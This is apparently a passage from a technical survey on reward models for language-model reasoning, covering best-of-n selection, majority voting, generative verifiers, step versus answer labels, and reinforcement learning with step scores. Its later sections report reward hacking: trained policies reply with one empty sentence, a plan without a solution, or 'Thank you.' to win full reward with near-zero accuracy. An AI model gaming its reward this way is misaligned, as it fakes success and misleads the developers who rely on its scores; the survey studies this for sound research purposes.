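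Best-of-n with a graded score works like an acceptance test whose threshold rises with n, since only about the top 1/n of samples can win. Its accuracy depends on the ratio t/f at that threshold. More samples help as long as the ratio keeps rising, but accuracy falls if the very highest scores go mostly to convincing wrong solutions, as happened for Cobbe and colleagues beyond 400 samples. The developer therefore has to choose n using problems with known answers that resemble the ones the system will face. Sriraman and Block agree with Huang and colleagues that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal when rewards are simply right or wrong.

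Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. Extended versions of both add many tests, so they used the original tests as the scorer and the extended ones as the ground truth. One function that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also converted them to integers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers. The weaker a model was with a single sample, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that were wrong. The formula predicts this trend even if f is the same for every policy, because a weaker policy gives the scorer more wrong samples to accept. Several models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

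Long searches are riskier when tasks vary in difficulty, because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues estimate that 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 87%, and 42% are hard, with p = 13%. They set t at 1 and f at 25%. A single unchecked sample is then right 56% of the time, and the formula gives ceilings of 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones, or 72% overall. The probability that a task is hard rises from 42% to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. If a false positive does as much harm as a correct solution does good, a second sample is worth drawing but a third isn't, even if sampling takes no compute.

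In the experiments, when the penalty for a false positive was four times the reward for a correct solution, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested. With smaller penalties, the best limit was much higher for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain why.

Varying difficulty has the same effect on the GSM8K results with flipped verdicts. With t = 90%, f = 10% and the average p of 20.9%, the formula gives 70%, well above the measured 53.1%. The average p doesn't reflect the hard problems, where most accepted samples are wrong.

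Proofs have no final answer to compare with an answer key, and automated judges still accept many wrong ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports tests in which judges were allowed to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. On solutions to Putnam competition problems, a vote among 16 verdicts from gpt-oss-120b, an open model, rejected 38.4% of the invalid proofs. OSVerify, a newer system in which one component proposes errors and another checks them, rejected 89.6% after the checking component was trained with reinforcement learning. It rejected 62.3% on solutions to the First Proof problems, which were not in the training data.

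With t = 95% and p = 10%, these rates give ceilings of 15% for the vote, 50% for OSVerify on Putnam problems and 22% for OSVerify on First Proof problems. The test sets are small, and the Putnam and First Proof sets each have fewer than 60 invalid proofs. The researchers also deliberately used weak models to imitate a judge working on problems too hard for it to judge reliably. Stronger models would probably reject more of these invalid proofs, but they may have similar trouble with harder ones.

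### Majority voting

Majority voting draws n samples and returns the most common final answer, so it needs no reward model. As n grows, the vote on each problem settles on the policy's most likely answer, and accuracy approaches the share of problems on which that answer is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling. More samples help on problems where the correct answer is the most likely one and hurt where a wrong answer is. If a policy gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among 1,000 samples is almost never right.

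*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) separates GSM8K problems by whether most of the samples were correct. When most were correct, voting chose a correct answer 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.7% for a trained scorer. When correct samples were a minority, voting succeeded 19.3% of the time, slightly less often than a random choice. Over all problems, the two methods nearly tied, at 75.4% for voting and 76.5% for the scorer. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the scorer did far better, cutting the selection error from 24.7% to 3.1%.

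Selecting answers with a poor reward model can therefore give worse results than voting without one. In the experiment with flipped verdicts, voting reached 45.5%, which beat the scorer with 30% of its verdicts flipped but lost to the one with 10% flipped. Real errors are less random than these flips, so the break-even point will differ from one reward model to another. Voting works only when answers can match exactly, which rules out proofs, essays and most code.

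### Generative reward models and what they cost

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a generative reward model whose score is the probability it gives to "Yes" after writing out a check of the solution. A single check may contain mistakes, so the model writes 32 and averages the results:

score = (1/32) · Σ P("Yes" | problem, solution, check k)

To produce training data for GSM8K, the researchers had another language model write checks with access to a reference solution, and kept the checks that reached the right verdict. The trained reward model works without a reference solution.

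One solution to a GSM8K problem overlooked the word "each" in a statement that two streaming services cost $10 each. A reward model that outputs a number directly scored this solution 0.999, while a generative reward model scored it 0.0015. On a harder problem, where the solution contained an algebra slip, the first model gave a score of 0.827 and the generative model narrowly rejected the solution with 0.438. Using a generative reward model based on Gemma 2 9B to choose among solutions written by Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. With training on GSM8K alone, the method also raised the share of MATH problems solved from 28% to 44.6%.

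Averaging many checks removes only the errors that vary from one check to the next. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated verdicts on the same solution aren't independent. If the model overlooks a flaw every time, running 32 checks instead of one won't catch it.

The checks also use computation that could have paid for more samples. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses on an equal budget. They used the same language model as policy and reward model and measured the cost of S solutions with V checks each as

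cost = S · (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. With 32 checks of twice the solution's length, each solution costs as much as 65 solutions without checks. At an equal number of solutions, the generative reward model looked efficient, since it matched majority voting with a quarter as many. At an equal cost, it needed eight times as much computation to match voting.

The table shows how much computation best-of-n with a generative reward model needed, as a multiple of what voting needed to reach its best result. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions.

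| Policy and reward model | Problems | To match voting | Gain over voting | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to check | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained to check | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | GPQA Diamond | – | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
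| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to check | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly 100% | 256× |

Most of these gains are small for the compute they require, and the small test sets make them hard to measure. Singhi and colleagues used 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA problems, so a gain of 3.8% on MATH is at most five problems, and 2.5% on GPQA is one or two. The near doubling on AIME 2024 is the most impressive result, although that test has only 30 problems. This result fits their finding that checks help most on hard problems, with a relative gain of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. The policy's most common answer is also most likely to be wrong on hard problems.

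Voting stopped improving at about 128 samples. A developer with little compute should therefore use it for sampling and voting, while one with enough for far more than 128 samples can make further gains mainly through better selection. With a generative reward model, the best number of solutions grew as compute to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as compute to the power 0.39. The best use of 100 times as much compute is therefore to generate about 14 times as many solutions and run six times as many checks on each. Training the reward model to write checks reduced the compute needed for a given accuracy by a factor of up to 16 compared with prompting alone, so these trade-offs will shift as models become better at checking.

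A reward model that outputs a number directly needs only one pass over each solution. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) argues that developers with limited computation can use what this saves to generate more samples.

If the reward model is a strong problem solver, the developer can ask it for the answer instead of having it check the policy's samples. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested this on questions about videos. In some cases the reward model was more accurate and used less compute when it answered without reading the samples. Checking didn't help, and sometimes hurt, where the accuracy of voting was already close to coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample. Checking was worth the extra compute only when voting fell short of coverage, the reward model was clearly stronger than the policy, and the two came from different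 model families.

### When no sample is correct

A reward model can't select a correct solution that the policy never wrote. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each CodeContests problem from eight Pythia models and didn't get one correct program. They suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. On the same problems, 10,000 samples raised Gemma 2B's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 0.02% to 7.1%. Even with perfect selection, it would fail on more than nine problems in ten. Letting the policy gather more evidence doesn't always raise coverage. It made no difference in *Selecting or Solving?*, where the policy could zoom in on videos and retrieve extra frames.

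Training can improve a policy's single-sample accuracy while making the policy limit best-of-n selection more. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their policy for longer, single-sample accuracy kept rising, but the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes over the data and then fell sharply. The policy had become overconfident and its solutions varied less, so the researchers stopped after two passes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a similar test for reinforcement learning, which compares coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) at 256 samples before and after training and reports it alongside single-sample accuracy.

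Sampling from a second policy can raise coverage when the two policies fail on different problems. Suppose each policy solves a different half of the problems, with a 10% chance per attempt, and never solves the other half. Twenty samples from one policy give 44% coverage, while ten from each give 65%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that splitting a fixed number of samples between two policies never gives lower coverage than the average of their separate coverages, weighted by each policy's share of the samples. The reward model then has to compare solutions from both policies, and the solutions from at least one policy may be unlike those in its training data.

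## Labelling every step or only the answer

How well a reward model picks out correct solutions depends partly on its training labels. Outcome reward models are trained on labels for final answers, and these labels cost almost nothing when there is an answer key. For a process reward model, a person or another model has to judge each step of the reasoning. Since 2022, researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether step labels are worth the extra expense.

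### What an answer label leaves out

An answer label marks a solution as correct even if wrong steps led to the right answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example that asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. Their policy correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

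An outcome reward model that reproduced its answer labels perfectly would score this solution 1. A process reward model estimates the chance that each step is correct, and a common score for the whole solution is the product:

score = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct) × … × P(last step correct)

Suppose the three steps, counting the final answer as one, get probabilities of 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90. The solution's score is their product, 0.04. An average would be 0.64, because the two high values would outweigh the low one. But the product is slightly biased against long solutions. If every step gets 0.98, a solution with ten steps scores 0.82 and one with thirty scores 0.55.

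On hard problems, language models often reach the right answer despite a wrong step. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a set of 3,400 model-written solutions in which annotators marked the first wrong step, if there was one. They found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with a right final answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets.

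An answer label also doesn't show where a solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues show a solution that averages the marks of a class in which 20 students scored 80, eight scored 90 and two scored 100. It correctly writes the total as 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2, but then rewrites this as 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100 and gets 83.33 instead of 84. Their outcome training gives every token of a wrong solution the target "incorrect", so the correct total has the same target as the error. To learn that the error is in the rewriting, the reward model needs other solutions that contain the same total and are labelled "correct".

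Correct solutions are scarce on hard problems. If 95% of the solutions to a problem are wrong, an answer label carries only 0.29 bits of information on average, because "incorrect" is easy to predict. If the solutions have ten steps and the first error is equally likely to occur at any of them, a label that gives its position carries 3.4 bits on average, about twelve times as much. Real errors cluster in the early steps, so the actual advantage is smaller.

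### Similar accuracy, fewer reasoning errors

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. One policy learned from answers alone, by repeatedly training on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions, which supervises every step. For each test problem, the researchers drew 96 solutions and chose among them by majority vote or by a vote weighted by a reward model's scores. Annotators then read 200 solutions with correct answers from most of these systems and looked for wrong steps.

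| Policy learned from | Selection | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own right-answer solutions | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

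The two policies gave wrong answers about equally often, but the one that imitated people made fewer reasoning errors. The reasoning-error figures are noisy. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both annotators had to agree on an error, and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

Replacing the outcome reward model with a process reward model made almost no difference. The drop from 4.4% to 3.5% amounts to about two solutions in 200. Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The outcome reward model's predictions on individual steps agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than calculating the final answer. The comparison was also unlikely to show a large advantage for the process reward model, which started from the outcome model's parameters and was trained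 on only 1,560 annotated solutions, with 9,856 step labels.

### 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison using GPT-4, problems from the harder MATH dataset and about 80 times as many step labels. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps such as a valid but unhelpful suggestion. They saw the right final answer but no reference solution, and they almost always stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The training problems included 4,500 from the MATH test set, which left 500 for testing.

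Labelling steps only up to the first error keeps step labels comparable with answer labels. Without an answer key, a labeller has to find a mistake before calling a solution wrong, so marking its position adds little work. With an answer key, as in the MATH dataset, labelling only the answer still takes far less work.

The researchers deliberately collected labels for solutions that misled their reward model. In each of ten rounds, they sampled many solutions per problem, scored them with the latest process reward model, and gave labellers mainly the highest-scoring ones with a wrong final answer. Each of these contained at least one wrong step that the reward model had accepted. Best-of-n would return these same solutions by mistake, so labelling them moves the training distribution towards the outputs that optimisation selects.

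Testing the method with human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers ran a smaller simulation with the finished process reward model as the labeller. In it, choosing convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random, based on the slopes of two fitted lines. When collecting human labels, the researchers had retrained, between rounds, the model that chose the solutions, but doing so in the simulation was unstable and brought no improvement.

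With 1,860 samples per problem, the process reward model selected a correct answer for 78.2% of the 500 test problems. It clearly beat both the outcome reward model and majority voting at every number of samples, and its lead widened as the number grew. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model's accuracy fell slightly with more samples, a mild case of overoptimization, while the process reward model's held steady.

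The process reward model still missed subtle errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag holding one ball of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The reward model accepted a solution that counted five ways for the two bags to end up with the same contents. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice moved and can return either.

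The large comparison isn't a clean test of the labels. The outcome reward model learned from a training set about ten times larger, with solutions drawn at random. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with small models, again using the large process reward model as the labeller. They trained three series of reward models on identical solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, and changed only the labels:

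- a label on each step, up to the first one that the large model judged wrong;
- one label for the whole solution, "correct" only if the large model accepted every step;
- one label from checking the final answer.

Step labels produced the best reward models at every amount of data, as measured by best-of-500. Whole-solution labels from the large model worked noticeably better than final-answer checks, because final-answer checks accept right answers reached by wrong steps. The further gain from step labels comes from knowing where the error is. The large model and the small models had similar designs, so human step labels might have been harder for the small models to learn from.

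The researchers also tried 100 samples per question on recent exams that GPT-4 couldn't have seen in pretraining.

| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
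| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, but the rows of its table add up to 234. The outcome reward model beat voting without a reward model only on the AMC, a mathematics competition whose problems resemble those in MATH. It did worse than voting on the three AP exams, which American school students take for university credit. The differences on the AP exams are two to five questions each, so they are only weak evidence that a reward model trained on answers loses more when the problems change.

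Lightman and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether the advantage would hold up under training against the reward model. Their scores are also out of date. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 87.1% on MATH from a simple vote among eight samples of an open model with 7 billion parameters.

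### Step labels estimated from continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels steps without human labellers. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how many completions reach the known answer. DeepSeek 67B solved 93.3% of GSM8K and 48.1% of MATH when a reward model trained on these labels selected among its samples. *Math-Shepherd* also used the reward model for reinforcement learning.

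Zhang and colleagues, who develop the Qwen models at Alibaba, used eight completions per step and counted a step as correct if any of them succeeded. If a completion succeeds with probability p, then

P(step gets the label "correct") = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

Suppose a model completes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step is labelled "correct" if at least one completion reaches the right answer. If the step is wrong but the model recovers in 20% of completions, the step is still labelled "correct" 83% of the time. On a hard problem where even a correct step leads to the answer in only 5% of completions, the correct step is labelled "incorrect" 66% of the time. The label measures whether the model can still reach the answer, which is different from whether the step is right.

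Continuation labels also change how developers should combine the step scores. Each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly. A ten-step solution with a 0.7 chance of success at every step would score 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked much better than the product for reward models trained this way, while the product worked better for those trained on judgements by people or language models.

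They then compared the sources of labels by two tests. One was best-of-8 on seven sets of problems. The other was ProcessBench, in which the reward model has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. With a for the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the right step and b for the share of flawless ones it accepts, the score is the harmonic mean

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

This is low if either share is low, and a reward model that accepted everything would score 0.

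| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The reward model trained on human labels did best on ProcessBench, although it had the least training data and all of it came from MATH problems. On Omni-MATH, it found 30% of first errors and accepted 86% of flawless solutions, compared with 12% and 54% for the model trained on the Qwen continuations. In best-of-8 selection, the model trained on the Qwen continuations scored highest of the four reward models, but none of them matched a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

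### Why best-of-n can misjudge a process reward model

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to best-of-n checking only final answers, which favours a reward model that tolerates wrong steps. In ProcessBench cases where the answer was right but a step was wrong, a published reward model trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels found the wrong step only 14% of the time, and the one trained on human labels found it 38% of the time.

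Developers who tune a process reward model for best-of-n may end up with one that works like an outcome reward model. In four published process reward models, the final step, which usually contains the answer, had the lowest score in more than 40% of the solutions. When the overall score is the product or minimum of the step scores, that step largely determines which solution is selected.

Best-of-n is still a good test when a developer only needs right answers to problems like those in the test, because that is what it measures. It misleads when the developer wants the reward model to check reasoning, or to work on problems without an answer key.

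Zhang and colleagues improved their labels by keeping only solutions for which the continuations and a language model's judgement agreed on the first error. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on it matched one trained on all of the language model's judgements. Their final 7-billion-parameter version was the first of their reward models to beat voting in best-of-8, at 67.6%, and it scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. A 72-billion-parameter version scored 69.3% and 78.3. An outcome reward model of the same size scored 68.9% in best-of-8 but only 38.9 on ProcessBench. Several of the same researchers had built ProcessBench, so results from other teams on the test are useful.

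*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines step and answer labels. It reports a slightly higher average best-of-n accuracy on MATH500 than the Qwen process reward model, which had many additional step labels. Filling in the missing step labels with automatic guesses worked much worse.

### What the theory compares

If answer labels carry so little information per solution, it seems that they should require far more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions the penalty is modest. They assume that each of a solution's H steps has a true reward and that the quality of the solution is the sum. Step labels reveal every reward, while an outcome label reveals only the total, R. The developer can still estimate step rewards by choosing the function r whose sums best fit the totals:

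minimise the sum over labelled solutions of (r(step 1) + … + r(step H) − R)²

This works because different solutions share steps. If two solutions differ in only one step, the difference in their total rewards equals the difference in reward for that step.

For any new policy, the theorem bounds the gap between its estimated and true average reward, up to a constant, by

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ) / N)

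Here N is the number of labelled solutions, M is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C is the largest factor by which the new policy raises the frequency of any step in any situation, compared with the policy that generated the training data. The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among the candidates.

Surprisingly, C concerns single steps. Suppose the old policy chooses at random between two options at each of ten steps, and the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. A new policy that always takes the first option takes it twice as often at each step, so C = 2. The new policy produces the full sequence of ten first options 1,024 times as often as the old one, and a simpler analysis of outcome labels would put 1,024 in the bound.

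Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed advantage of step labels probably comes from weak algorithms. Three features of the theorem limit this conclusion for chains of thought. First, it holds only up to polynomial factors, which can amount to a lot of data, since doubling the number of steps multiplies the sufficient number of solutions by eight. Second, the situation at each step in text normally includes everything written so far, so the last step already identifies the whole solution and C can be as large as the ratio for full sequences. This is also true with step labels, so the comparison still holds, but both guarantees are weaker. Third, and most importantly, the theorem treats the total as the true quality. If the total only records whether the final answer is right, the face-mask solution gets a perfect total despite its wrong step, and the theorem does not help find that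 step.

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) addresses the harder task of judging individual steps. A step label would reveal a bad step directly, but with outcome labels alone, a learner can detect it only through its effect on the distribution of outcomes. The less damage the step does, the more data the learner needs. If a bad step cuts the chance of a right answer from 30% to 5%, a standard statistical test needs about 32 solutions with the step and 32 without it to detect the effect reliably. If the policy usually recovers and the chance falls only to 25%, the test needs about 1,250 of each.

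Jia and colleagues also prove that a step's advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of success, can serve as an optimal process reward, whereas rewarding the raw continuation score, which is the chance of success after the step, can lead to a worse policy. For example, a step that lowers the chance from 90% to 60% has a higher continuation score than one that raises it from 10% to 30%, even though only the second step is an improvement.

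### Step judgement from answer labels alone

Fan, Cong and colleagues (September 2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, obtained strong step judgements without training on step labels. Their generative reward model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels every step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. They train this model with reinforcement learning, giving a response a reward of 1 if its prediction about the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels do not affect the reward. Training makes a whole response more likely, including its reasoning and step labels, when its reward is above the average for responses to the same solution.

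Training on 3,200 answer-labelled solutions to MATH problems raised a 4-billion-parameter reward model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 78.3, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9. The same training raised a model without long reasoning from 63.8 to 77.7. Training the same starting model to solve problems instead of judging solutions gave a score of 62.8, so the improvement isn't a side effect of better mathematics.

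The improvement depended on the written reasoning. Training added 13.9 points with reasoning, but only 0.7 when the reward model had to output its labels directly. An earlier answer-label method, which derives step scores without written reasoning, reached only 41.5 with the same starting model and 197,000 labelled solutions.

Fan and colleagues offer an explanation from information theory. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D whether the final answer is right, and R what the model has encoded before it starts to reason. If P is the share of wrong predictions about D, and H_b(P) is the uncertainty in bits of an event with that probability, then

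information in Z about Y, given R ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R)

The right-hand side is the initial uncertainty about the answer, minus a loss for wrong predictions, minus the uncertainty that remains once the step labels are known. If the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, 5% of the predictions are wrong and the remaining uncertainty is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.61 bits of information about the steps.

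The bound doesn't show that the reward model locates errors, because reasoning that only concluded "this solution is wrong" could satisfy it. The bound can't exceed 1 bit, since the final answer is either right or wrong. If half of all ten-step solutions are flawed and the first error is equally likely to be at any step, specifying whether there is an error and where it first occurs takes 2.7 bits. The evidence that the reward model finds errors therefore comes from experiments, and it has exceptions. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model, predictions about the answer kept improving while the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. In a manual check of 60 cases for the weaker version, the reward model found the first error in 47 and also explained it correctly in 38.

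This training improved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model by 25 points at locating errors but had little effect on how well it selected answers. In best-of-8 on five problem sets, the model reached 72.8% before the training and 73.3% after it, compared with 67.8% for voting.

### Which disagreements are real

The apparent conflict between the 2022 and 2023 experiments comes mostly from scale. Uesato and colleagues compared a few step labels with many answer labels, and Lightman and colleagues found in their small-model comparison that these give similar results. Few right answers on GSM8K have wrong steps, so answer labels work best there. The near tie between the two 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward models is consistent with the large gap in the 2023 paper, because eight samples leave a reward model little to choose from and the 2023 gap widened as n rose towards 1,860.

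Researchers disagree more substantially about why step labels help. Lightman and colleagues say they help because they show where the errors are, while Jia and colleagues attribute the advantage to shortcomings in the algorithms that learn from answer labels. Fan and colleagues' results favour the second explanation for mathematics, since a different way of learning from answer labels achieved far more with a sixtieth of the data. But their starting models could already check steps to some degree, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that ability came from step-by-step judgements in earlier training.

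Answer labels remain at a disadvantage when a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues expected answer labels and step labels to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. On tasks for agents that use tools, Fan and colleagues' method raised accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, to at most 49.1%. They attribute these limited results to failures such as a missing action or too little evidence, which don't always correspond to a visibly wrong step.

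Search agents have the same problem. *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can answer correctly from memory after a useless search, and an answer label then rewards the search too. The paper's agent, trained with feedback on each search step, retrieved more of the relevant documents than agents trained on final answers and did better on Bamboogle, a question set outside its training data. The agents also differed in design, including an explicit check for unsupported claims, so the whole difference can't be credited to the labels.

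## Reinforcement learning for reasoning: learned scores and answer checkers

Most comparisons of step labels with answer labels use the reward model only to choose among a fixed policy's solutions. Reinforcement learning needs a more reliable reward model because it also changes the policy. If the policy writes an overrated output once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-n seldom returns it unless n is in the thousands. In training, each update makes high-scoring outputs more common, and the next update starts from the changed policy. If every update doubled the odds of that one output, it would make up 45% of the policy's outputs after 13 updates. Best-of-n would need about 6,000 samples per prompt to return it that often.

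Many experiments on reasoning use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt with one another. The policy writes a group of responses, the scorer gives each one a reward rᵢ, and the program computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. If one response in a group of eight earns 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is 2.6 and theirs is −0.4. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct solution, but it does the same for a wrong one that the scorer accepts by mistake.

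### Policies trained only on step scores

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, with process-reward scores as the only reward. They tried two published process reward models. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used the last step's score as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is meant to find the first wrong step, so they used the lowest step score.

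With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy in this second run ended up answering every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no wrong step, so even its lowest step score is high. The paper's summary combines the two runs, giving rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%.

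The policy trained against the Skywork scorer wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To see how much of its reward came from style, the researchers rephrased its solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the policy's average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain isn't evidence of better reasoning either, since accuracy on the training problems had hardly risen.

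Tiwari and colleagues also tested the Qwen scorer and a larger Skywork scorer on ordinary solutions. They changed the solution or the question and recorded the average change in score.

| Change | Qwen scorer | Skywork scorer (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question altered | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

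Both scorers seem insensitive to style here, although rephrasing later cut the trained policy's score by a quarter under the smaller Skywork model. The policy had learned to exploit a weakness that barely affected the scores of ordinary solutions. Both scorers also gave similar scores with and without the question, which may explain why a sentence that fits any question could earn full reward.

The researchers also searched directly for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search succeeded against the smallest Skywork scorer but failed against the Qwen scorer. The Qwen scorer still broke down completely in training, so resistance to this kind of attack does not reliably predict whether a scorer is safe to use in reinforcement learning.

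A policy of this size can solve almost no AIME problems, so it had little chance of raising its reward by answering correctly. The same scorers might do less harm with a stronger policy.

### Summing step scores or taking the lowest

To turn step scores into credit, the training algorithm usually gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones. This rewards the policy for padding its solutions. Ten correct steps worth 0.8 each add up to 8, and ten harmless restatements with the same score would double the total. An easy extra step can also cancel the penalty for an error.

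Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw a related failure. Their reward model gave high scores to opening steps that set out a plan and negative scores to wrong calculations. When the step scores were added up, the policy learned to write the plan and leave the problem unsolved. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy's average on five sets of mathematics problems had dropped to about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5.

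Their alternative, PURE, credits the lowest-scoring step and every step before it with that lowest score, and gives later steps no credit. The table applies both rules to an invented solution with an error in its third step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (wrong) | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Credit by summing | 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Credit by minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

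Summing the step scores reinforces the opening of a failed solution, while taking their minimum makes every step up to the error less likely. Adding good steps can't raise the minimum, so padding a solution doesn't increase its reward.

A policy can still keep its minimum score high by writing very little. In the run with process rewards alone, the policy began producing irrelevant replies such as "Thank you.", or nothing at all, at about step 270. The reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for such a reply cannot take into account that no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this hacking in all their experiments with process rewards alone. The Qwen scorer in the 2026 study, which also used the minimum, failed in much the same way.

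Until that point the method worked well. The best version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on process rewards averaged 49.3 across five test sets, compared with 48.3 for one trained by checking final answers, and runs with process rewards needed about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. A third version used process rewards on every problem and also checked answers on a tenth of them. It remained stable and averaged 53.3, but nearly all of its lead came from one small test set, AMC23. On the other four, the three versions averaged between 45 and 46. With two other starting models, the mixed version led by 2 to 3 points.

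These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run. A developer who trained on process rewards alone would still need some problems with known answers to decide when to stop training.

### Training with an answer checker

When the training problems have known answers, developers don't need a learned score. A program extracts the final answer from each response and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if not. For code, the program runs unit tests. DeepSeek-R1 popularized this method, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

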